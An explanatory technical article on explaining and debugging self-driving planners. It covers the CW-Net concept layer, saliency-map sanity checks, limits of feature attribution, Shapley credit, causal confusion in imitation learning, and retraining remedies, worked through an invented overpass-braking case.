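Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) makes every choice of path depend on named concepts. Researchers at MIT and the self-driving company Motional published it in *Nature* on 2 September 2026.

The planner they modified works by scoring candidates. It generates many possible paths and computes an internal description zᵢ of each path i in the current scene. A final layer R turns that description into a score, and the car follows the path with the highest score:

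rᵢ = R(zᵢ)

Nobody can read zᵢ, which is a long list of numbers. CW-Net replaces the final layer with two smaller networks. The first, C, converts zᵢ into scores for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle", "close to another vehicle" or "close to cyclist". The second, R′, computes the path's score from those concept scores:

cᵢ = C(zᵢ), rᵢ = R′(cᵢ)

The rest of the planner stays frozen. The researchers train C to predict concept labels on recorded scenes, and train both parts to pick the same path as the original planner. The training set contained 130 million examples, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*.

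A simplified version with two concepts shows how a concept can cause braking. Suppose each path's score is

fast × (0.5 − stopped vehicle)

The concept "stopped vehicle" has a score of 0.8 for both candidate paths. Holding speed has a "fast" score of 0.9, so its total is 0.9 × (−0.3) = −0.27. Braking has a "fast" score of 0.1, so its total is −0.03, and the car brakes because this total is higher. If an analyst sets "stopped vehicle" to 0.1 for both paths, the totals become 0.36 for holding speed and 0.04 for braking, and the car holds its speed. This shows that the concept was a necessary cause of the choice to brake. The real R′ is a small neural network rather than a simple formula, but the same intervention works on it and needs no image editing.

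The researchers also built an alternative in which the original planner drives and the concept scores appear only on the display. They acknowledge that this version may be less faithful, since its concepts have no role in the decision. A VLA's text has the same weakness.

### Three unexpected stops

The researchers installed CW-Net in a Motional test car with a safety driver. They chose an early experimental planner with known gaps because it would produce more surprises.

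In one case, parked cars kept the self-driving car from moving on after it stopped in a drop-off zone, although the zone itself seemed the obvious cause. The display showed a high score for "close", the concept for being within 3 metres of another vehicle.

*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes a car that repeatedly braked near a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although no such vehicle was there. Removing the cone showed that it was not a necessary cause of the braking, but did not identify what the planner was responding to. Tomov attributes the response to the planner's past training data.

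In the third case, the car stopped every time it approached a cyclist, so the driver assumed the planner was taking the cyclist into account. But the score for the cyclist concept was low, and the driver became more cautious. Later analysis showed that the planner had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and a backup braking system had stopped the car each time. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* adds that perception had detected the cyclist correctly, but the experimental planner was not set up to receive cyclists as input.

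In this case, the absence of a concept from the display was informative. The car's behavior looked perfect from outside. The display could not show that the backup system was braking, because that system is outside the planner. Finding this out took a separate analysis, similar to checking the command log.

### Whether the display helps people

An early version of the work, from 2024, included an online study with 120 people in the United States. They watched real videos of the three stops and then rated the safety driver's first, mistaken explanation from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). Half also saw the concept explanation, while the other half saw only a statement that the car had learned from expert human drivers.

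The people who saw the concepts rated the mistaken explanation 3.37 on average, compared with 5.46 in the other group. The difference was large, at about one and a half standard deviations. It was largest for the cyclist and smallest for the parked cars.

The study shows that people change their minds when they get a specific explanation, but not that they can tell a right explanation from a wrong one, because the comparison group received nothing relevant to the stop. A fourth video showed another case of phantom braking, with "approaching stopped vehicle" as the explanation. Again, the people who saw the explanation differed significantly from those who did not. The researchers later found that the concept had not caused this stop. The part of the planner that generates candidate paths had failed, and they dropped the video from the results.

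According to The Rundown, the published version uses different studies. One involved nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts. In another, with 99 participants, some people saw concept explanations and others saw the car's speed and steering. Participants predicted what the car would do, and the concept explanations helped, including in surprising events. Prediction is a better measure than agreement because an explanation that is merely persuasive should not improve it. Speed and steering data are also a more demanding comparison than an empty statement. Neither study tested whether the display prevents crashes.

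### Whether such concepts are faithful by construction

Eoin Kenny, the paper's lead author, told MIT News that CW-Net is "causally faithful in how it makes decisions". Tomov makes the same case, contrasting CW-Net with natural-language explanations, which people can understand but which may be inaccurate. The argument is that path scores depend on the scene only through the concept scores, so whatever made one path score higher than another must have acted through the concept scores.

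That is a stronger guarantee than any VLA's text can offer, but it covers only the scoring step. As the fourth video shows, if the path generator never proposes a sensible way to continue, the scoring layer can only choose among bad options, and the concept scores will not explain why a good one was missing. The guarantee also does not cover a system that overrides the planner, as in the cyclist case.

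The guarantee also covers only the concept scores and doesn't ensure that their names are accurate. Engineers attached the label "approaching stopped vehicle" to an output of C, and the score can rise for things that are not stopped vehicles. In the early version, the concept fired in 89% of the cases where the car was approaching a stopped vehicle, but only 20% of its activations were correct. For "close to another vehicle", 10% were correct, and for the cyclist concept, practically none were. The average across all concepts was 23%. The Rundown notes that the published supplement also shows classification errors.

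Four out of five activations were false, so a "stopped vehicle" on an empty road was an ordinary error for that planner. The display shows that the concept activated, but not whether a cone, a shadow or a patch of wall triggered it.

Another result from the early version suggests that the scores carried more information than their names imply. Using only eight or ten such concepts, CW-Net chose the same path as the original planner about 95% of the time. Labels that were so often wrong would be unlikely to achieve this if they conveyed only what they name. Each score is a continuous number computed separately for every path, and training rewarded the network for reproducing the original choices. A "stopped vehicle" score may therefore also encode how unlikely the original planner was to choose that path. The concept would then still be a real cause of the braking, but its name would be misleading.

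The researchers expect better-trained planners to separate concepts more clearly on their own. They also argue that imprecise concepts may reflect a fault in the planner rather than in the method. If a planner cannot tell a red light from a green one, the confusion in its concept scores would explain why the car fails to stop.

This works well for the cyclist, where the weak concept reflected a real gap in the planner. But a concept score can also be wrong because of C. If C was trained on noisy labels or too few examples, it may fail to distinguish red from green even when the planner's internal description separates them clearly. The display would look the same in both cases, but an engineer could tell them apart by training a second, larger classifier on the same internal descriptions. If that classifier separates the colours easily, the fault is in C.

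Engineers also have to install CW-Net before the event. In simulations, the early version's average driving results were nearly the same as the original planner's, but phantom braking is rare, so the two planners could still behave differently at the moment under investigation. If engineers add CW-Net after a car has braked without it, they must first check that the modified planner brakes on the same recording.

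### A concept display in the overpass case

Suppose the planner in the invented overpass case has a concept layer of this kind and produces the same brake scores as before. For the original recording, the display shows "approaching stopped vehicle" at 0.83, which a reader would naturally connect with the lorry on the shoulder. The analyst repeats the four removal runs and notes the concept's score in each.

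| Version of the scene | "Approaching stopped vehicle" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.83 | The car brakes |
| Without the shadow | 0.80 | The car brakes |
| Without the lorry | 0.77 | The car brakes |
| Without both | 0.08 | The car holds its speed |

The analyst then returns to the original recording, sets the "stopped vehicle" concept to 0.08 and leaves the image and all other concepts unchanged. The car holds its speed, so the planner did brake because of this concept. But in the run with the lorry removed, the concept stays at 0.77, although the picture contains no vehicle, only the shadow of the bridge. In this planner, "stopped vehicle" also covers a dark band across the road, which the display would not have shown without that run.

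## How far a decision can be attributed to an image region

In the overpass case, the saliency map attributed 55% of the brake score to the shadow, but removing the shadow lowered the score by only 0.04, partly because the lorry alone was enough to make the planner brake. Saliency maps can also mislead for other reasons, some of which apply even when a single object caused the braking.

### Maps that hardly depend on the model

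A saliency map can explain a planner only if a different planner would have produced a different map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the map after each step. They also trained a new network to memorise training images with shuffled labels. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

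Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the weight-randomization test. Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients during backpropagation, failed, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. A bridge's shadow on a sunlit road has long, sharp edges, so these methods would probably highlight it for any planner.

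With many layers randomised, the Integrated Gradients map still showed the outline of the bird in the photograph, but the ranking of its signed values had lost all relation to the original almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline survives because the method multiplies each gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline, which keeps the shape of the picture even if the gradients are random. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, also found that this multiplication produces similar maps whatever the model's weights.

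This is a problem in the overpass case if the baseline is an evenly sunlit road, which differs from the recording mainly at the shadow and the lorry. Integrated Gradients would then assign much of the credit to those two regions for almost any network. The analyst can check by scrambling the planner's weights, say 20 times, and making a new map each time. If the shadow averaged 50% of the credit in these maps, the trained planner's 55% would be little evidence that it had learned to react to shadows.

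Later researchers disputed how much a failed test proves. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so trained and untrained networks may both respond to it, and similar maps would then be correct. They designed tasks in which only part of the image determined the label. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended on the espresso. Guided Backprop now passed, because the trained network's map marked the espresso and the random network's map marked both. They still accept that a map must depend on the model, but they suspect the test is too easy to separate good methods from bad ones.

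In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to ranking methods by this test. A method that returned fresh random noise would score very well, because two noise pictures have nothing in common. In their experiments, Guided Backprop did worse than plain gradients on the randomisation test but much better when they hid the regions it had marked and measured the effect on the output. They also argue that randomising the upper layers should leave part of a correct map unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no upper layer can, so the map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. That argument does not explain why Guided Backprop's maps hardly changed when the lower layers were random too.

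The result also depends on how researchers measure similarity. *Playing the network backward*, a 2026 study of attribution, leaves out one common measure because of Binder and colleagues' findings. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which studies a medical image classifier, one map kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 after full randomisation, where 1 would mean the same pattern. But the top tenth of patches before and after overlapped by only 10.9%, about what chance would give. The method would therefore be rejected on cosine similarity alone but accepted on patch overlap alone.

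For object detectors, which many driving systems use for perception, the choice of network may matter more than the choice of saliency method. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, scored how strongly saliency maps changed when the network's weights were randomized. EfficientDet-D0 got 7 points with all four saliency methods, and SSD got 5. Faster R-CNN got 5 with the two versions of Integrated Gradients but only 1 with the two versions of Guided Backprop. The scores are rough because they come from visual inspection of 15 detections per combination. EfficientDet-D0 also lacks the type of unit at which Guided Backprop discards negative gradients, so on that network the method works much like a plain gradient.

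Planting a known cause is a stricter test than randomisation, because a method that returns noise cannot pass it. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, used such a test to check their own mapping method. Their program changes an image as little as it can to shift the model's output by a set amount, and the map records how much each pixel changed. The maps revealed the planted mechanism, but comparing the model's outputs did not. They caution that the maps are noisy and depend on the program's settings.

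### What attributions cannot determine

Even a map that depends on the model may not answer an investigator's question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values.

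The theorem concerns questions about how the model would respond to a limited change in a feature, such as whether the output would rise or fall. Attributions alone don't guarantee better answers than guessing. If a rule for reading them detects a real effect at least 80% of the time for every model that has one, its worst-case false-alarm rate among models without the effect must also be at least 80%.

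Suppose a brake score depends only on how dark a band on the road is, from 0 (sunlit) to 1 (black). The baseline darkness is 0 and the recorded darkness is 0.8.

| How the score responds | Score at 0 | Score at 0.7 | Score at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Rises early, then stays level | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Rises to a peak, then falls | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Completeness makes the attribution 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 in all three cases. But making the band slightly paler would lower the score in the first case, leave it unchanged in the second and raise it in the third.

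The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its actual value and that the baseline lies outside the range of changes being considered. It also assumes that the family of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the recorded input with different behaviour further away. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition. Attributions give the right answer for linear models, which don't meet it.

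This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't prove that the maps of any particular planner are useless. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. On the three image datasets, plain gradients and two other local methods did no better. The image experiments treated single pixels as features, and one pixel rarely has much effect, so these experiments are weaker evidence about a region as large as a shadow. The theorem does extend to groups of features.

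As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose asking an exact question and running the model to answer it. Suppose an investigator wants to know whether changing one feature by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%, in a model whose output cannot change faster than the feature does. Under their formula, each randomly chosen change has a 40% chance of revealing such an effect if it exists. Five runs would find it with probability 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, and would never report an effect that isn't there. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For ten features, they calculate that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs.

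An investigator needs far fewer runs to test one particular change. Testing whether the planner still brakes when the shadow is removed from every frame takes one run if the planner is deterministic, plus the controls for the edit. The answer is reliable but narrow, since it doesn't show what the planner would do if the shadow were half as dark.

### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights are neither complete nor linear in this sense, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. The main dispute about them began with text classifiers. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction. They compared the weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word, and found little agreement. They then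 shuffled the weights or searched for a set as different as possible from the original, and the prediction often stayed almost the same.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had altered a trained network's weights one input at a time, which doesn't show that any trained model would produce those weights. They therefore trained whole models to make similar predictions with different attention. This sometimes worked, so their results also suggest that attention is not always faithful. In another test, they set all the weights equal, reasoning that if the model does just as well that way, the original weights explain little.

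Later studies support both sides. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training method failed to produce different attention weights in two tasks, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Attention may be harder to replace in tasks that depend on it more. But *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) describes a way to train models to give certain words little weight while still relying on them.

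Researchers therefore have to check for each model whether attention explains its decisions. Most of the disputed classifiers had a single attention layer, but a driving VLA has many, and information from different image regions mixes as it passes through them. Comparing the attention weights with the effects of removing objects, as Lusvarghi and Gozalvez did for PlanT 2.0, is a more direct check than judging whether the highlighted objects seem sensible.

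### Dividing the credit between two causes

If two objects act together, even exact measurements don't settle how much each contributed. The four removal runs of the overpass case gave scores of 0.90 with both objects, 0.86 without the shadow, 0.84 without the lorry and 0.12 without either. The Shapley value of an object is the average change in the score when the object is added, taken over every possible order. With two objects, there are two orders:

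- Shadow: ½ × [(0.84 − 0.12) + (0.90 − 0.86)] = ½ × (0.72 + 0.04) = 0.38
- Lorry: ½ × [(0.86 − 0.12) + (0.90 − 0.84)] = ½ × (0.74 + 0.06) = 0.40

The same four scores support three different accounts of the objects' effects.

| Measure | Shadow | Lorry | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the score when the object alone is removed | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Rise in the score when the object alone is added | 0.72 | 0.74 | 1.46 |
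| Shapley value | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.78 |

Only the Shapley values add up to 0.78, the full difference between the scene with both objects and the scene with neither. The formula guarantees this sum, so it is not evidence that the values are shares of blame. Removing one object at a time shows that the car would still brake if an engineer dealt with one object and left the other, but it badly understates the effect each object can have by itself.

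The Shapley values average these two situations, which can hide the most important difference. Suppose a second planner brakes only when it sees both objects.

| Objects in the scene | Planner in the overpass case | Second planner |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow and lorry | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Lorry only | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Shadow only | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Neither | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Shapley value of the shadow | 0.38 | 0.38 |
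| Shapley value of the lorry | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Removing the shadow would stop the second planner from braking but not the first. Nobody could tell the two apart from their Shapley values.

The values also depend on how the analyst divides the scene, even when the planner stays the same. Suppose the lorry's cab and trailer count as separate objects, and the cab, the trailer or the shadow alone is enough for a score of 0.90. Each then gets a third of the 0.78, or 0.26. If the lorry counted as one object, the shadow would get half, or 0.39.

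*Local Additive Feature Attribution* stresses that the analyst must also choose what it means for a feature to be absent. The analyst can replace the shadow with sunlit road, as in the removal runs, or average over what usually appears there given the rest of the picture. If a bridge is in view on a sunny day, a shadow usually appears, so averaging mostly puts the shadow back. Averaging can even give credit to the bridge when the planner ignores bridges, because a bridge makes a shadow likely. The clearest way to report a joint cause is to give all four scores and state that either object was enough.

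### Causes outside the image

A saliency map of an image divides credit only among parts of that image, but planners also receive the car's speed, past motion and route. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) measured how much these other inputs matter, using vision-language driving models trained on about 50,000 examples from recorded drives. The models received their speed, past positions and route as text. The researchers removed different inputs, retrained the model each time and scored its plans from 0 to 100. The table shows the results over three seconds for models based on Qwen2.5-VL. The open-loop score compares the plan with a human driver's path, and the closed-loop score comes from a simulation in which other road users don't react.

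| Inputs and output | Open loop | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| Images and all the text, with written reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| All the text, no images and no reasoning | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Images and text without past motion, with reasoning | 82.82 | 87.93 |
| Images only, with reasoning | 54.56 | 79.19 |

The model without images did as well as the one with them. In a separate test, the researchers kept the model that used images unchanged but showed it a different, contradictory scene, and it still scored 92.36 and 92.27.

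They then altered the motion text for a version of the first model with additional reinforcement learning. Adding a sideways velocity equal to 10% of the car's speed moved the end of the planned path by 5.89 metres on average, about twice as far as the car would have drifted at that velocity. When they mirrored the past path, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right, the model reversed its planned manoeuvre, but its written reasoning still supported the original direction in every sample they inspected. A third model, OmniDrive, also reversed its plans. Song and colleagues did not run these tests on the model without images, so the results show two kinds of dependence on text in separate but closely related models.

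The scores understate how much a driving model needs to see. A car's path over three seconds follows largely from its current motion, so a model can score well by extending that motion. The images also seem to show a single moment, which can't reveal the car's speed, so any planner would have done worse without the text. Song and colleagues consider the high scores a weakness of the benchmark. The blanking tests on AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models showed that other models do use their cameras.

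The shares in an image map add up to 100% even if the image hardly affected the decision, which can mislead an investigator. In the overpass case, the image did matter, because the double removal lowered the score from 0.90 to 0.12 while the speed and route stayed the same. But the speed may also have been necessary. The analyst can check by replaying the event with the same images and a lower stated speed, and can test the route and past path in the same way.

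### Evidence from earlier frames

Many planners carry information from one frame to the next, so the image at the moment of the brake command may not contain the main cause. The attribution method of Yang and colleagues covers six camera images taken at the same moment. If a planner also uses earlier images, hiding a region in the current ones does not remove the information stored from earlier frames, so the region may look less important than it was.

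Suppose a planner's brake score is 80% of its previous score plus 20% of the evidence in the new frame, starting from zero. A reflection gives evidence of 1 in each of the first three frames, which raises the score to 0.20, 0.36 and then 0.49. In the fourth frame the reflection is gone, but a road sign gives weaker evidence of 0.6. The score becomes 0.8 × 0.49 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.51, and the car brakes. A saliency map of the fourth frame could mark only the sign, although about three quarters of the score came from the reflection.

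Song and colleagues show that a planner's record of the past can determine the direction of its plan, though their planner received past positions as text, not past images. For a planner with a visual memory, the analyst can make a saliency map for every frame still in memory. The analyst can also erase an object from only the first half of those frames, then from only the second half, to see when it affected the plan. If the object appears in both halves, its presence in either may be enough to produce the same decision, so the analyst should also erase it from all the frames.

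### Which claim each method supports

Much of the confusion comes from using "cause" for claims of different strength. "Influenced" means only that changing the region changes the output. "Necessary here" means that in this recording, with everything else fixed, the car would not have braked without the region. "Sufficient across these variations" means that the car braked in every version of the scene that the analyst tried with the region present.

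In the overpass case, the shadow and the lorry each influenced the score. The decision required at least one of them, and either was enough, though the runs tested whether each was enough in only two versions of one scene. The table assumes that the analyst has run the controls for each method.

| Method | "Influenced" | "Necessary here" | "Sufficient across these variations" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map from gradients, Integrated Gradients or Grad-CAM | Only a suspicion to test | No | No |
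| Attention weights | Only a suspicion to test | No | No |
| Map from hiding many regions at random | Yes, in partly hidden images | No | No |
| Shapley values from edited scenes | Yes, if the value is not zero | No | No |
| Removing one object | Yes, if the score changes | Yes, if the car no longer brakes | No |
| Removing objects in every combination | Yes | Yes, for single objects and groups | Only for the combinations tried |
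| Search for the smallest change that flips the decision | Yes, for the changes taken together | Yes, for the changes taken together | No |
| Altering the speed, route or past motion | Yes, for that input | Yes, if the car no longer brakes | No |
| Simulation with varied positions, speeds and timings | Yes | Yes, if it first reproduces the event | Yes, within the range simulated |

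## Confirming the cause on other scenes and repairing the model

All the results so far in the invented overpass case come from one recording, in which either the shadow or the lorry was enough to make the planner brake. An engineer deciding whether to retrain the planner needs to know whether it does the same on other roads, which one recording can suggest but not confirm. After retraining, the engineer has to check that the car no longer brakes for the false cue and still brakes for real hazards.

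### Testing the trigger on fresh scenes

1. State the suspected trigger precisely enough that two people would pick the same scenes, for example "a bridge shadow across the whole lane and a lorry parked on the shoulder, both within 60 metres, with the lane ahead clear".
2. Collect scenes that contain it, from drives that played no part in forming the hypothesis.
3. Make a matched copy of each scene with the trigger edited out and everything else unchanged.
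4. Run the same software on both versions and note whether it brakes.

The analyst has to choose the scenes without looking at what the car did in them. Choosing only scenes where it braked would make the trigger seem more powerful than it is. Saliency-map statistics can help find risky recordings, but scenes chosen that way would also be a biased sample.

In the overpass case, the analyst collects 200 new scenes. The planner brakes in 60 of the original scenes and in 8 of the edited versions.

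| | Edited version: brakes | Edited version: holds speed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: brakes | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Original: holds speed | 2 | 138 | 140 |
| Total | 8 | 192 | 200 |

McNemar's test uses only the scenes in which the two versions gave different results. There are 56 of them, and if the edit had no effect, they should split about evenly, with 28 each way. The actual split is 54 to 2. With b and c as the two counts, the statistic is

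(b − c)² / (b + c) = (54 − 2)² / (54 + 2) = 48.3

If the edit had no effect, a value above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time, and a value of 48.3 or higher would occur less than once in a billion times. The statistic does not measure the size of the effect, which was a drop in braking from 30% of scenes to 4%, or 26 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 20 to 32.

Real comparisons are often less clear. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano, 2026) compared two versions of a driving VLA on the same 150 simulated scenes. The new version scored higher in 37 scenes and lower in 26. If neither version were better, a split at least that uneven would still occur about one time in five.

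The result in the overpass case is strong, but the planner held its speed in 140 scenes that contained both the shadow and the lorry, so the pair is far from sufficient on other roads. Comparing those scenes with the 60 might reveal what else matters, such as the height of the sun or the car's speed. Because the edit removed both objects at once, the analyst has to run all four combinations of shadow and lorry again to learn whether either one is enough elsewhere, and still needs control edits of the same size.

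The calculation also assumes that the scenes are independent. If all 200 came from five bridges, the statistic would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

### Causal confusion

A planner may react to a false cue because of how it learned to drive. A network that imitates human drivers is trained on what they did but not why, so it can come to rely on something that merely accompanied their braking. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a camera view that includes the dashboard. A light there comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the network learns to brake when the light is on. An identical network trained with the dashboard hidden has to use the road instead, and it drives better.

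Ordinary tests do not reveal the fault. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, the driver brakes in ten separate stretches of ten frames, and the light in each frame shows whether the brake was on one frame earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of each stretch and the first frame after it, so it matches the driver in 980 frames. But when the network drives, the light comes on only after the car has braked, so a network that waits for the light never starts braking. If another system applied the brakes once, the network would keep braking.

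The researchers produced the effect in MountainCar (a simulated car that has to climb out of a valley), Hopper (a one-legged simulated robot) and three Atari games. They trained otherwise identical networks on the same demonstrations, with and without an extra input that showed the previous action, which in the games was a small number on the screen. The networks with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to match those without it, or never matched them. In Pong, the network with the extra input predicted the expert's moves better but scored lower when it played.

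De Haan and colleagues cite earlier driving results from the video game GTA V. A network that also received the car's past positions had a lower prediction error on unseen demonstrations than one without them (0.834 against 0.989). When driving, however, it averaged more interventions (2.94 against 1.30) and more collisions (6.49 against 3.38). Causal confusion would produce this pattern, but the scores alone do not prove that the network was copying its past actions.

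Their remedy is to find the true causes by intervention. They describe each situation by n separate factors, any of which may or may not have influenced the expert, so there are 2ⁿ possible selections. One network learns to act on any of them:

π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G)

X is the list of factors and G is a list of ones and zeros. Multiplying them hides the factors marked with a zero, and the network also receives G, which identifies the hidden factors. The network then performs the task with different selections of factors, and a linear regression estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the total reward. In another version, an expert gives the correct action for the situations in which the network's actions differ most between selections.

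In MountainCar and Hopper, this method identified the true causes within tens of trial runs. In Pong and UpNDown, it scored as well as a comparable network that never received the previous action. Asking an expert did not work in the Atari games.

The method depends on having separate factors, which a camera image does not provide. When the researchers deliberately mixed the factors in MountainCar, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs, and from −140 to −165 with expert answers. They tested the remedy only in these simple tasks. On a road, a trial run with the wrong selection could cause a crash, so the trials would have to run in simulation. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that needs neither rewards nor an expert, because it intervenes only on the starting state. The researchers prove that,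 under certain assumptions, this method never hides a true cause, but they tested it only on two simple control tasks.

Causal confusion may still affect current planners. Hiratsuka and colleagues suspect that their VLA relies too much on its own recent motion, because in 64% of its front collisions the final plan contained no braking. They tried an older remedy, hiding parts of the motion history during training, and found no clear gain.

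### Adding data that contains the trigger

The same paired test can show whether a repair removed the false cue. Suppose engineers retrain the overpass planner and run it on another 200 scenes. If it brakes in 9 originals and 8 edited versions, the shadow and the lorry no longer make a noticeable difference. If it brakes in 20 originals and 3 edited versions, braking is about a third as common as before in both, but the planner still relies on the false cue. An average score could improve in either case, so it wouldn't show whether the repair had removed the cue.

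The most direct repair is to add recordings in which drivers passed such shadows and lorries without braking, which weakens the link between the trigger and the braking. More data like the original recordings may not help, since some networks in de Haan and colleagues' tests never recovered.

Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data*, trained an emergency brake for the carmaker Li Auto on up to a billion short driving sequences. People labelled only a small part of the data. A "teacher" network labelled the rest, and a "student" network learned from the teacher's labels. The hand-labelled examples were mostly dangerous events and the others mostly ordinary driving, so the teacher tended to classify safe situations as risky. Such errors can grow as the data grows. The team therefore added a check that rejects implausible labels based on the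 movement of the car and other road users.

Performance in simulation improved steadily as the data grew from a million sequences to a billion. On the road, over more than a billion kilometres, the brake activated correctly over 100 times for each false activation. Accident-free mileage was 35% higher than with an older brake that used only fixed rules. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of more data from that of a different design.

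The team does not report testing any particular false cue, so the evidence supports only an improvement in average performance. The brake also receives the tracked positions of road users instead of images, so it could not detect the error if the perception system reported a shadow as a stationary car.

### Guiding attention during training

Engineers can also train a network to direct its attention to relevant objects. Porres, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models*, did this with CIL++, an end-to-end model that drives in the CARLA simulator. They made masks that marked vehicles, pedestrians, signs, traffic lights, lane markings and road borders near the car. To the usual penalty for deviating from the expert's driving, they added ten times

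Σⱼ Mⱼ log(Mⱼ / Aⱼ)

where Mⱼ is patch j's share of the mask and Aⱼ is its share of the attention in the network's last attention layer. Suppose the mask covers two of four patches equally. If the attention is spread evenly over all four, the penalty is log 2, or 0.69. If 90% of it is on the two relevant patches, the penalty is 0.11. The car needs no masks once training is over.

| Training data | Routes completed without guidance | With guidance |
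|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 16% | 65% |
| 14 hours | 41% | 79% |
| 55 hours, more varied roads | 70% | 73% |

The guided model still completed 71% of routes with 14 hours of data and deliberately flawed masks. The gain at 55 hours is smaller than the variation between test runs, although the infraction score (where 1 means no infractions) improved from 0.51 to 0.70.

These are average scores. The attention maps also became easier to read, but the researchers had trained them to match the masks, so their readability does not show what drove the decisions. By the last attention layer, information about a shadow may already have spread to other patches. In the overpass case, the masks would leave out the shadow but include the lorry, because it is a vehicle, so guidance might remove the shadow as a trigger while strengthening the lorry's effect.

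Later work obtains the guidance in other ways. *End-to-End Visual Autonomous Parking via Control-Aided Attention* (2025) uses the regions to which the steering and speed commands are most sensitive. *FocusDrive* (2026) uses human-reviewed annotations of what a driver should focus on. *AUGUstus* (2026) trained a VLA to write its reasoning, and this spread the model's attention from the vehicle ahead to pedestrians, cyclists and other cars. Hiratsuka and colleagues' new version instead uses a learned mask that limits how much of the image the path-planning part can use. Its mean score rose from 0.479 to 0.517, but chance could explain the difference.

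*Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) explicitly targets causal confusion by training the planner on perception outputs as well as expert paths. Its main evidence is again an overall result, a 48.64% success rate on a simulated driving test. None of these results shows that a model stopped reacting to a specific false cue.

### Training on counterfactual cases

*Counterfactual VLA* (Peng, Ding and colleagues, 2025; published at CVPR 2026) describes a vision-language-action model trained to check its own plan. The model first writes a rough plan, such as "keep speed, then turn right". It can then describe what would happen if it followed that plan, and revise the plan before computing the path. For training, the researchers selected scenes in which the model's path improved when they gave it the human driver's rough plan. A larger model then explained what was wrong with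 the original plan.

The reported 17.6% reduction in path error is relative to a model that writes no rough plan. The closest comparison is with a model that writes one and never revises it. The table gives the average path error (ADE) in metres for the best of six paths.

| Version | Path error |
|---|---|
| Rough plan only | 0.841 |
| Rough plan only, with further training on the selected scenes | 0.791 |
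| Counterfactual training, reasoning switched off | 0.790 |
| Counterfactual training, model chooses when to reason | 0.765 |
| Counterfactual training, reasoning always on | 0.932 |

About two thirds of the improvement from 0.841 to 0.765 remains when the model never writes a counterfactual. Further training on the selected scenes produces almost the same gain. The share of planned paths that collided with another road user fell from 2.24% to 1.91%.

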